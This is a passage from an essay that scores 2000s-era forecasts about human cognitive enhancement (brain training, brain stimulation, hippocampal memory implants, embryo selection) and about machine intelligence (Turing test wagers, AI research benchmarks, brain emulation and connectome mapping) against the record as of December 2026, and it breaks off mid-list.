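People improve at the exercises they practise, but researchers dispute whether this produces far transfer, meaning improvement at tasks that have little in common with the exercise. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, combined 14 meta-analyses of training that included memory exercises, video games and music lessons, covering nearly 22,000 participants. The raw estimate of far transfer was 0.12. When they kept only studies whose control group did some other activity, and corrected for journals' tendency to publish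 positive results, the estimate fell to 0.00.

Many researchers in the field disagree, and a group of 48 argued in 2019 that training programmes differ too much to be judged together. Gobet and Sala tested this objection and found that chance could explain all the variation between types of training. Their conclusion relies heavily on their own meta-analyses, but newer evidence is consistent with it. In *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?*, 103 healthy older adults spent three months on a commercial brain-training app or a control activity. The app's users got better at its games but did no better than the control group on other cognitive tests.

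Electrical stimulation has done slightly better. In transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), electrodes on the scalp pass a weak current through the brain to make cells easier or harder to activate. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 randomised trials in which healthy adults trained with either real or fake stimulation. Real stimulation added 0.19. The benefit was clear on the tasks people had practised, but on other working-memory tasks it was smaller and could have been due to chance.

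A related method uses alternating current to strengthen rhythms in brain activity. *A meta-analysis showing improved cognitive performance in healthy young adults* (Lee, Lee and Kang, 2023) found small benefits across 56 studies with 1,797 participants. Most studies used a single session, so they cannot show whether anyone became more capable in daily life. Side effects such as tingling, itching and flickering vision were common but mostly mild.

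| Method | Who took part | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Modafinil, one dose (Roberts and colleagues) | Healthy, rested adults | 0.12 |
| Methylphenidate, one dose (Roberts and colleagues) | Healthy, rested adults | 0.21 |
| D-amphetamine, one dose (Roberts and colleagues) | Healthy, rested adults | None detected |
| Brain training, far transfer, corrected (Gobet and Sala) | Children and adults, some with learning disabilities | 0.00 |
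| tDCS added to training (Wang and colleagues) | Healthy adults | 0.19 |

An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would be 3 points on an IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points. That comparison is generous, because these experiments measured narrow tasks, and a better score on a memory test doesn't amount to a higher IQ.

### A memory implant

Theodore Berger, Robert Hampson and colleagues built the device that comes closest to what BT meant by electronic memory enhancement. It works in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that turns experiences into memories. Signals there pass from a region called CA3 to a region called CA1. The implant imitates that step:

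1. Electrodes record the firing of cells in CA3 and CA1 while a person does a memory task.
2. Software learns, from the trials the person gets right, how the pattern in CA3 predicts the pattern that follows in CA1.
3. When the person sees something new, the software calculates what CA1 should do.
4. Electrodes stimulate CA1 with that pattern.

The system only has to learn the relationship between input and output, not decode what a memory means. Vinge had hoped this kind of shortcut would make building on the brain easier.

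The chip worked very well in rats. According to *Memory Prosthesis*, animals with a chemically damaged connection between CA3 and CA1 succeeded on fewer than half of the trials in a memory task without the chip, and on more than 90% with it.

The first human results came in 2018, from eight people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. They saw an image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. Stimulation with each patient's own pattern improved performance by 37% on this short-term task and by 35% on a later test of whether they recognised the images. These are relative gains, so someone who would have recognised 40 images out of 100 would recognise about 54. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, a 2026 review, reports that patterns derived from the model did significantly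 better than random stimulation of the same strength and frequency, so it is unlikely that any burst of current would have worked as well.

The patients were still a poor guide to healthy people, because epilepsy often damages memory. The same laboratories later tested people with a history of head injury, in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*. They then tried a simpler design, with fixed stimulation patterns meant to strengthen memory for particular kinds of image, such as animals or buildings. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024) reported that stimulation significantly changed performance in about 22% of the combinations of patient and image category, with almost twice as many improvements as declines. Nearly all the improvements were in people with impaired memory who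 received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

Other researchers stimulate the left side of the temporal lobe only when brain activity suggests that a person is about to fail to store a word. *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* reports that people recalled more words from lists learned with this stimulation than from lists learned without it. Here too, the device helps when memory is working badly and may help little when it is working well.

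*Advances in neuroprostheses*, another 2026 review, calls memory implants "still largely exploratory" because scientists do not fully understand how human memory works. After eight years of human research, there is still no product. The studies have tested memory for pictures and word lists in hospital, where it is hard to reproduce how people use memory on a normal day.

### Choosing among embryos

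Genetic selection avoids having to alter a brain that has already developed. Couples having fertility treatment usually produce several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and add up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict the child's intelligence. The parents can then choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence.

The expected benefit depends on the number of embryos and the accuracy of the prediction. If a score explains a share *R*² of the differences in IQ across a population, the average gain from picking the best of *n* embryos, compared with picking at random, is approximately

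gain = *i* × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. We divide by two because siblings differ less in their genes than strangers do. The number *i* is how many standard deviations the best of *n* random draws lies above the average. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

Suppose a couple have ten embryos and a score that explains 10% of the differences in IQ. Half of 10% is 0.05, whose square root is about 0.224. Multiplying by 15 gives 3.35 points, the typical spread of the embryos' predicted IQs. Multiplying that by 1.54 gives the average gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score, about 5 points.

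| Share of IQ differences explained | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 5% | 1.3 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 20% | 2.7 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

Each extra embryo adds much less to the expected gain from selection between ten and a hundred embryos than between two and ten. Few couples will ever have a hundred embryos, so better genetic prediction is the more practical way to increase the gain.

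Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the best-known estimates in 2014. They put the gain at 4.2 IQ points for choosing the best of two embryos, 11.5 for ten, 18.8 for a hundred and 24.3 for a thousand. The first three figures match the bottom row of the table because Shulman and Bostrom assumed that predicted IQs among a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Under the formula, that requires a score that explains half of all differences in IQ.

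No such score existed. *SRG 4*, a set of 2014 reading notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, mentions an estimate that common genetic variants account for about half of the differences in adults' fluid intelligence. But the scores researchers could build explained only 1% or 2% of those differences, so parents using one to choose among ten embryos would have gained about 2 IQ points. The physicist Stephen Hsu guessed that geneticists would need data from a million people to build a good score.

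Study samples passed a million in 2018, when a study of 1.1 million people led by James Lee produced genetic scores that explained 7–10% of the differences in cognitive performance. This was much more than scores explained in 2014, but still far below half. Most participants had reported only their years of education, which is a rough substitute for an intelligence test. Scores also tend to predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, partly because they reflect the advantages that educated parents give all their children.

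In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues used theory and simulations to estimate that selecting embryos with the genetic scores then available would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. They couldn't wait for tested embryos to grow up, so they also looked at large families with adult children. In most of those families, the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest.

The same uncertainty applies to IQ. In the worked example, with a 5-point average gain, the chosen embryo would become a higher-scoring adult than a randomly chosen sibling only about 64% of the time. (This assumes a correlation of 0.5 between siblings' IQs.)

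Companies began selling the service anyway. In October 2024 The Guardian reported that a US start-up, Heliospect Genomics, was privately telling couples that choosing among ten embryos would add more than six IQ points. By the formula, a gain that large requires a score that explains about 14% of the differences in IQ and loses no accuracy within families. By 2025 Nucleus Genomics and Herasight were openly offering IQ predictions for embryos in the United States, for about $6,000 to $50,000.

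The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2024 that selecting embryos by genetic scores was not ready for clinical use. The scores work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the mostly European research samples. Patrick Turley and colleagues warned in 2021 that choosing embryos for educational success could also increase the risk of bipolar disorder, because some of the same genetic variants affect both.

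No embryo-selection company can yet compare its predictions with the adult intelligence of children born through its service. A child from an embryo chosen in 2025 will be 25 in about 2050. If the method works as advertised, the first of these children will start work with IQs a few points higher than their siblings' on average, and there will be very few of them.

### Repeated selection and gene editing

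Much larger gains would need many rounds of selection without waiting for each generation to grow up. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos might raise IQ by up to 65 points, and ten rounds by up to 130. This is why Bostrom thought genetics could eventually produce a population whose average member was more intelligent than anyone who had ever lived.

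Those figures assume that prediction stays accurate as the embryos become less like anyone in the original studies, and nobody has shown that it does. Scientists have bred mice from lab-grown eggs and sperm but have not established a safe way to do the same for humans.

Gene editing faces a different difficulty because intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects, and researchers often know which stretch of DNA contains a useful variant but not which letter matters. Changing one variant would do almost nothing, and changing hundreds would multiply the risk of damage. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018, but he had tried to make the children resistant to HIV, not more intelligent. A Chinese court sent him to prison the following year.

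### Should easy gains exist at all?

In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Bostrom and Anders Sandberg had given a general reason to expect small gains. Natural selection has been adjusting the human brain for a very long time. If a simple change, such as a little more of one chemical, improved thinking with no drawbacks, a mutation would probably have produced it and its carriers would have left more descendants. So anyone proposing an enhancement should be able to explain why people have not already evolved that way.

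They thought there were good answers in some cases:

- Conditions have changed. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was expensive when food was scarce and matters little now.
- People want things that evolution does not favour. Selection rewards leaving descendants, which has little to do with proving theorems.
- Evolution could not get there. A useful design may require several changes that are harmful one at a time, or there may not have been enough time for a good variant to spread.

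Much of the record fits the idea that enhancement involves trade-offs. Stimulants made people in the knapsack experiment work harder but less systematically, which looks like a trade-off that the brain had already balanced without the drugs. Brain stimulation has had similar results. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh in which stimulating one area helped people learn new number symbols but made it harder for them to automatically use what they had learned. Stimulating another area had the opposite effect.

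The exceptions also fit the argument. Modafinil works best on people short of sleep, and staying alert at night under electric light is a recent demand. The memory implant helped mainly people with impaired memories, and the argument doesn't rule out repairing a brain that no longer works as it evolved to. Embryo selection chooses among existing genetic variants rather than requiring a new design. Those variants exist because selection has not yet removed harmful mutations, or because higher intelligence has not always meant more children. In Iceland, variants associated with longer education became rarer over the twentieth century because people who carried them had fewer children on average.

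However, the argument is easier to apply once the results are known, because its three broad exceptions can explain almost any success. Small gains may also have simpler causes, such as bad theories or short trials. The failed memory drugs are the hardest results for it to explain. The companies were trying to help people whose memories had deteriorated, and the argument gives no reason to expect that to fail. Ignorance of how memory works explains those failures better than the brain's good design does.

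This partly supports Yudkowsky's comparison between enhancing a brain and enlarging a living bird. Nobody has found a large, safe improvement by trial and error, which would have counted against it. But few researchers have tried to push healthy people far beyond the normal range, so the strongest form of his claim remains untested.

### Verdicts on the enhancement forecasts

| Forecast | Record by December 2026 | Verdict |
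|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: adults re-engineered for greater rationality, 2015 | No such treatment | Missed |
| Yudkowsky: people modified as children begin to contribute, 2030 | No known cohort | Almost certain to fail |
| A sample view in The Uncertain Future, 2008: drugs and interfaces raise scientific productivity at least tenfold, starting almost at once | Small effects on laboratory tests | Missed |
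| Sententia: more cognition-improving drugs widely available and widely used, no date | Wide use of older stimulants, no new memory drug | Right about demand only |
| Lynch: disputes over having to use neurotechnology, 2020s | No drug or device useful enough to require | No sign yet |
| BT: electronic memory enhancement, 2020s | Small studies in patients | Demonstration only |
| Bainbridge's contributors: "neuroceuticals" cure mental illness with negligible side effects, 2030 | No cure of this kind | Far behind |
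| Bainbridge's contributors: limits on taking in information largely removed, 2040 | No such technique | No sign yet |
| Bainbridge's contributors: memory enhancement improves cognition, 2050 | External storage only | Depends on the definition |

One of Lynch's forecasts was nearly right. He expected arguments about compulsory brain testing between 2010 and 2020, and in 2019 a Chinese primary school made pupils wear brain-monitoring headbands. He also forecast a broader wave of neurotechnology lasting until 2060, but 16 years after it was supposed to start, there is little sign that companies gain an advantage by enhancing their workers' brains.

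One method in the 2050 memory forecast was external storage, which anyone who searches old messages on a phone already has. If that counts as memory enhancement, the forecast came true decades early, without changing the brain. The other method was nerve growth factors, proteins that help brain cells survive. Michael Rafii and colleagues tested using a virus to deliver the gene for one such protein in 49 people with Alzheimer's disease. They reported in 2018 that the treatment was safe enough to continue studying but had not slowed the patients' decline.

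## What became of machine intelligence and of plans to copy the brain?

Between 2005 and 2026, AI went from recognising objects less well than two-year-olds to solving famous open problems in mathematics. Drugs, implants and brain stimulation changed healthy minds very little in that time. Plans to reach machine intelligence by copying a brain also did badly. By December 2026 researchers had completely mapped the wiring of a fly's brain, but nobody had built a copy that could do everything the fly does.

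### The route that worked

The systems behind this progress are neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives from the layer before, giving some of them more weight than others. Engineers don't choose the weights. A training program sets them, and for a language model it works roughly like this:

1. The network reads a passage of text and gives every possible next word a probability.
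2. The program compares these probabilities with the word that actually comes next.
3. It adjusts every weight slightly, in the direction that would have made the right word more likely.
4. It repeats this over trillions of words.

Developers then give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematical exercises and programming tasks, and adjust the model to make it more likely to repeat whatever led to correct answers. When they connect it to tools such as web search and a programming environment, it becomes an "agent" that can work through a long task by itself.

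The basic idea was decades old. The journalist Robert Wright interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, in 1983, but admits in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* (Wright, 2026) that he did not grasp the power of Hinton's approach. The later change was in scale. In 2012 researchers used two graphics cards made for video games to train a network that beat every rival at recognising objects in photographs. Eight years later OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 with more than half a million times as much computation. Doubling computing power every 18 months would have produced about a 40-fold increase in that time. Most of the increase came from companies buying far more chips and running them for longer.

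Few forecasters of the 2000s described anything like the systems of 2026. Kurzweil expected scientists to reverse-engineer the brain first, and Yudkowsky hoped for a program that would rewrite its own code. The nearest description came from the 12 people in the 2011 Oxford poll who expected a design substantially inspired by the brain. Neural networks borrow the idea of many connected cells from biology, but nobody derived the 2026 systems from brain scans.

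### Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test

Kurzweil's forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 is unusually easy to score because he bet on it. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor took the other side, with $20,000 at stake for charity. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules:

- Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of conversation in all.
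- The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

A session repeats this at least three times. The rules don't specify how many trials the computer must pass, and they leave further details to a committee with one member from each side and a neutral third. They also exclude judges and human contestants whose intelligence has been raised by a neural implant, genetic engineering or an outside computer. The implant clause has been unnecessary so far, but the clause about outside computers matters more because a judge in 2026 could easily ask a chatbot for help.

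In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego released the best-known evidence that a program can pass for a person in conversation. Judges chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then picked which was human. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 126 students and 158 people recruited online took part. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang, and 36% of the time when it was given only a basic instruction. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

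A perfect imitation should get about 50%, so 73% means judges found the machine more convincing than the real person. They tended to treat typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human, and a machine can learn to produce both. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen's conclusion that the test "increasingly" measures "humanlikeness" rather than intelligence.

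Five minutes is a short conversation, and the researchers supplied the persona. A replication with 205 new participants extended the conversation to 15 minutes, and judges still picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. In Finland, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had the model write its own instructions from the game description given to human players. They expected it to fail because there is much less Finnish than English text to train on. At the end of the 36 games, 17 judges correctly identified the human, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. Judges who relied on slang and grammar did worse than chance. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the typical judge asked only about five questions, so they tested the model much less thoroughly than a two-hour interview would.

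Machines have therefore passed short versions of the test at least four years before Kurzweil's date. The version in the bet is harder, and a determined judge with two hours could probe for mistakes that casual players never look for. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil rejected a supposed pass by the chatbot Eugene Goostman and expected a long period of dubious claims. In September 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a pass under the bet's rules before 2030 at 85% (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020).

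Other forecasts about machine conversation were too early. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. This came true about 25 years late. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that people often mistake the 70% figure for the pass mark. BT expected that by 2006–2010 there would be chatbots that 95% of people could not tell from humans, and these arrived about 15 years late. The 95% figure is hard to test, because when people choose between two candidates, half of those who can't tell will guess correctly.

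Kurzweil's translating telephone was similarly late. He expected it by 2009, but it was in 2025 that Google began selling a phone that translates calls between English and Japanese in an imitation of the speaker's voice.

### Exams, software and research

BT forecast in its timeline that AI would gain progressively higher qualifications, from a GCSE in 2008–2012 to a master's degree in 2016–2020. Machines reached GCSE level very late, then reached the higher levels almost at once. GPT-4, released in March 2023, did well on a wide range of school, university-entrance and professional exams. If that counts as reaching all four levels, BT was 11 years too early about the GCSE, eight about the A level, six about the degree and three about the master's. Its next forecast, a PhD in the 2020s, looks about right.

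BT also expected computers to write most of their own software by 2017. They didn't, but by 2026 AI agents were doing a large amount of the research and development at leading AI laboratories, according to company reports cited in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). It is fair to call the forecast nine years late for those laboratories, and the delay is probably longer for the rest of the software industry.

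Jaffe and Sherburn took it for granted that machines could program, and set out to measure a different skill, deciding which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. In each of eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, a person or a model designed the experiments, and the same coding agent carried them out. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor. The researchers recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

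Jaffe and Sherburn scored the models by how quickly they got results. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score and the model reached it in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 times the expert standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Among the best models, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, ignoring how much computing it took, had doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also point out that they chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, which much research lacks.

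*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished physics calculations from specialists. One problem is to find the spacing of the first disturbances that form when a fluid flows over a flat plate, which requires simulating the flow and measuring the result. A world expert would typically need about a day or less per problem, and an expert from a neighbouring specialty much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 without hints, at a cost of under $3 each. Without internet access, it solved 46.

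The examiners at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the specialists, they found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The test has weaknesses. Each agent attempted the problems only once, and some of the specialists had used AI while working out their answers. But a few leaked solutions could hardly explain success on 49 problems from 11 areas of physics.

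These calculations apply known methods to new cases, but there is evidence of more original work in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues list open problems that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The problem is whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down after starting from a smooth flow, and the agents proved that they can. The list also includes a long-standing conjecture about percolation, the mathematics of how connections form in a random network. Some of the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical training.

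In 2009 the median participant at the AGI-09 conference gave AI an even chance of producing Nobel-quality science by 2045. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but solving a Millennium Prize problem is work of comparable standing, so the forecast now looks too cautious. The participants got the order of their milestones about right, with schoolwork first, then conversation, then great science. BT's forecast of an AI Nobel laureate is still undecided. The 2024 prizes in physics and chemistry went to people for work on AI.

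### Where machines are still weaker

AI agents had not made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by October 2026. Chandra and colleagues think the difficulty lies in the work that comes before a calculation with a checkable answer. Someone first has to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into something one can calculate. When a problem proves too hard, a good physicist finds an easier one that is just as interesting, but in the team's experience agents do this poorly. Agents asked to invent problems dwelt on details that physicists found dull. The team could not quantify these impressions and acknowledged that other researchers might have had different experiences.

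*PHYRD* (2026) tested a related skill with 63 problems that required agents to derive published physics results and 43 that changed the theoretical assumptions. Some of the remaining failures were algebra mistakes, but others were errors in the structure of the theory or missing steps in the argument.

Weakness in open-ended judgement fits the way developers train these systems. A program can grade proofs or code millions of times, but nobody has an automatic way to grade whether a question was worth asking. That limit may be temporary, because choosing the next experiment also looked like a matter of taste until recently, and TasteVal measured that ability.

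Machines fall short more clearly in physical work, where no robot in 2026 could take over the whole job of a plumber, a nurse or a cleaner. Language models learned from existing text, but there is no comparable stock of recordings of manual work. Robots can also learn by practice, but only in real time, and they sometimes break things. BT's forecast of robots "physically and mentally superior to humans" in the 2030s is therefore much further from coming true physically than mentally.

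### The sceptics

Forecasts that AI would take a very long time should be checked in the same way as those of Kurzweil and BT. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson published one of the best sceptical essays of the period, *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), after reading Kurzweil's 2005 book. He wrote that, if forced to guess, he would call human-level AI "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", though he noted the obvious potential for black swans (surprises that nobody can foresee).

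Aaronson's main reason was that researchers could not yet answer much easier questions they would have to settle first. In mathematics, he argued, even the greatest researchers had been unable to say anything very useful about how far they were from their goal. He had also worked in AI, including on a team of football-playing robots, where he learned a lot about making robots pass a ball but little about intelligence. He saw exciting progress in the field, but no reason why it should lead to the final goal within anyone's lifetime.

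Yudkowsky replied in the comments that if nobody knows how to build AI, nobody can know that it is far away, and that Aaronson was treating his own ignorance as information. He said flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible when they were five years away.

Yudkowsky was closer to right than Aaronson about human-level AI. Aaronson's premise that nobody could tell how far away it was was reasonable, but it supported a very wide range of dates rather than a guess of centuries. In only 18 years, machines have done so much of what he thought remote that his guess is almost certainly wrong. His remark about black swans was an honest hedge, but it doesn't make the guess right, just as BT's preface doesn't make its dates right. Yudkowsky's own record was mixed. In the same comment he dismissed Moore's law as a guide to AI, although growth in computing power turned out to matter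 enormously, and his best guess of 2020 for AI had been too early.

Aaronson also doubted that people would have uploaded their minds to computers or escaped biology by 2045, and no evidence so far counts against that view.

Other estimates also now look too pessimistic. Around 2012 the economist Robin Hanson informally asked about ten AI experts how far their own specialties had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years. AI Impacts reports that around half said 5–10% of the way, which at a steady pace would mean at least 200 years from start to finish. A 1972 poll did better. Its 67 respondents, who worked in or near AI, gave a median of 50 years for machines with adult human intelligence, which pointed to 2022. In 2002 John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, thought it might take five years or 500, though he doubted it would take that long. His range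 was too wide to be much use for planning, but it fairly reflected how uncertain the timing was.

### "Equivalent to the human brain"

Whether human-level AI has arrived depends on the definition. The interviews of 2011 and 2012 that gave a 50% chance of it by 2035 covered only science, mathematics, engineering and programming. By that standard, the forecast had nearly come true nine years early. In the Oxford poll, human-level AI meant a machine that could substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks. No machine can do that yet, and the agents that Chandra and colleagues tested still needed a person to set their direction, but the poll's median forecast of 2050 looks too late.

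The 2085 median from Bainbridge's survey is harder to score than either. It required only the knowledge and computing power for machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain", and scorers could disagree about at least four things in that wording:

- "Functionally" might refer to what a brain achieves or to how its parts work together. A machine that proves theorems has some of the brain's abilities without working like a brain.
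- Brains also move bodies, regulate hormones and, most people would add, feel pain. The wording does not limit the comparison to intellectual work.
- The knowledge to build a machine could exist before anyone builds it, and it's not clear how one would prove that.
- A machine might match the brain at any price, or only at a cost comparable to a person's. AI Impacts notes this ambiguity in human-level AI generally.

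AI has also developed too unevenly to have matched people on a single date. It was far better than people at arithmetic from the beginning, overtook them at specialised physics calculations around 2026, and was still worse at plumbing then. The forecast of 2085 was almost certainly decades too late if equivalence means doing intellectual work as well as people do. If it means reproducing what the brain does internally, the forecast can't be judged yet, and 2085 may even be too early.

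| Forecast | Record by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| BT: chatbots that 95% of people cannot tell from humans, 2006–2010 | Fooled most judges in short tests from 2025 | About 15 years late |
| Kurzweil: phone translates in the speaker's own voice, by 2009 | On sale in 2025 | About 16 years late |
| BT: AI reaches GCSE to master's level, 2008–2020 | All levels reached in about 2023 | 3 to 11 years late |
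| BT: computers write most of their own software, 2013–2017 | Agents do much of the work at leading AI laboratories | About 9 years late |
| Yudkowsky: AI, 2020 | Only narrow systems at that date | Missed |
| Bainbridge's contributors: personal AI adviser, 2025 | Many people ask chatbots for personal advice | Roughly true |
| BT: AI gains a PhD, 2020s | Research-level results in mathematics | True of the ability |
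| BT: AI wins a Nobel Prize, 2020s | Prizes only for people who worked on AI | Undecided |
| Kurzweil: Turing test, 2029 | Short versions passed | Ahead of schedule |
| Kurzweil: full range of human intelligence, 2029 | Gaps in physical work and judgement | Undecided |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence, 2005–2030 | In some fields only | Undecided |
| BT: robots physically and mentally superior, 2030s | Far behind physically | Too early to judge |
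| AGI-09: Nobel-level science, 2045 | A Millennium Prize problem solved | Too cautious |
| Bainbridge's contributors: equivalent to the human brain, 2085 | Depends on the meaning | Far too late, or undecided |
| Aaronson: human-level AI in centuries or millennia | Most of the distance covered in 18 years | Almost certainly wrong |

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Many people in the 2000s thought copying the brain was the dependable way to build a machine mind, because it did not require working out what intelligence is. Kurzweil based his forecast of when a machine would pass the Turing test partly on this approach. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes his claim that brain-scanning resolution was doubling every year and that models of the brain were following close behind.

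The most ambitious attempt to copy the brain was the Blue Brain Project, started by the neuroscientist Henry Markram in Lausanne in 2005 with a supercomputer from IBM. At first he was careful about dates. Boston University's *Mind over matter* reports that in a May 2006 talk he said the project would probably "outlive all of us". The first phase alone, a model of about 10,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, would take up to two more years.

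But three years later, at the TED Global conference in Oxford in July 2009, he said of building a human brain, "we can do it in 10 years". He joked that if it worked, the team would send a hologram to TED to talk, as Fildes reported in *Artificial brain '10 years away'*.

A human brain has very roughly ten million times as many neurons as the rat model. Closing that gap in ten years would have required the model to double in size about every five months. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows only about 100-fold in a decade. Markram's team could therefore have reached the target only by greatly simplifying its neurons, but the project's main purpose was to model them in biological detail.

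In 2013 the European Union made the idea the centre of the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme that cost around €600 million. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its narrow focus and management, and Markram lost control of the project in 2015. The project turned to brain atlases and shared computing tools, and it closed in 2023 without having simulated a human brain. Blue Brain's best-known result, from 2015, was a model of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, five years after the forecast date for the hologram.

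### The emulation roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) made a more careful forecast in *Whole Brain Emulation*, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. They distinguished a simulation, which imitates what a system does, from an emulation, which also reproduces its internal processes. They hoped that emulating a brain would require little understanding of it as a whole, only a record of its parts and the rules for how each part responds to its neighbours.

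That works only if the brain's workings below some level of detail can be replaced with a simple summary. Sandberg and Bostrom listed 11 candidate levels, from whole functional modules down to quantum physics. Most people at the workshop expected the right level to be between 4 and 6.

| Level | What the model includes | Calculations a second | Earliest year, cautious trend | Earliest year, optimistic trend |
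|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Every neuron, its connections and its firing | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Also the voltages and currents in each part of a cell | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of chemicals in each part | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |

Each year is when $1 million would buy enough computing power to run a human brain in real time. The cautious trend is based on ordinary computers and the optimistic one on supercomputers. At level 5, for example, the model divides the brain's cells into 10¹⁵ compartments and updates each one 10,000 times a second. Each update takes about 1,000 calculations, so the model needs about 10²² calculations a second.

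A project with $1 billion could start about 19 years earlier on the cautious trend and 11 years earlier on the optimistic one, which for level 4 means 2023 or 2008. Frontier, a US government supercomputer that cost about $600 million, first passed 10¹⁸ calculations a second in 2022. The cautious date was therefore one year too late, and the optimistic date was 14 years too early.

So a shortage of computing power no longer explains why there is no level 4 copy of a human brain, though level 4 may not be detailed enough. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* found published estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸ calculations a second. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that each tenfold increase would add about five years to the wait, so that range implies about 80 years of uncertainty. It also makes it impossible to say whether Kurzweil was right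 to forecast a $1,000 computer as powerful as the brain by 2025. A graphics card at that price performs about 10¹⁴ simple calculations a second, which is more than enough by the lowest estimate but far too few by the highest.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded in their roadmap that if level 5 was enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades earlier. They called the roadmap a first draft. In 2008, they thought existing computers might already be powerful enough to emulate a honey bee.

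### Maps of a fly and a piece of a mouse

Brain mapping has made more progress than brain emulation. In October 2024 an international team called FlyWire published the full wiring, or connectome, of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. To make such a map, researchers cut a brain into thousands of extremely thin slices, photograph each one with an electron microscope and trace every cell from slice to slice. So far, machine intelligence has contributed more to this work than it has gained from it. Neural networks did most of the tracing for the fly brain, and people corrected the mistakes.

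In April 2025 another team, MICrONS, published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of some 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched films, so they could compare that activity with the wiring.

A mouse's brain is roughly 500 times larger than that sample, and a human brain is more than a million times larger. The images of the cubic millimetre took about 1,600 terabytes. At that rate, a human brain would need around two billion terabytes, close to the one billion that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008. Bainbridge's contributors expected all the connections in the human brain to be mapped by 2050. That leaves 24 years to increase the volume mapped more than a millionfold, which is conceivable only if imaging and tracing become vastly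 cheaper. Kurzweil predicted that instruments able to scan the whole brain in enough detail would arrive in 2020–2025, a period that has already passed.

### Why a wiring map is not a working copy

A connectome shows which cells connect and where. To run it as a brain, someone also has to specify how each cell behaves, and much of that information does not appear in the images:

- how strongly each connection affects the next cell, which its size reveals only roughly;
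- how readily each type of cell fires, which depends on tiny channels in its membrane;
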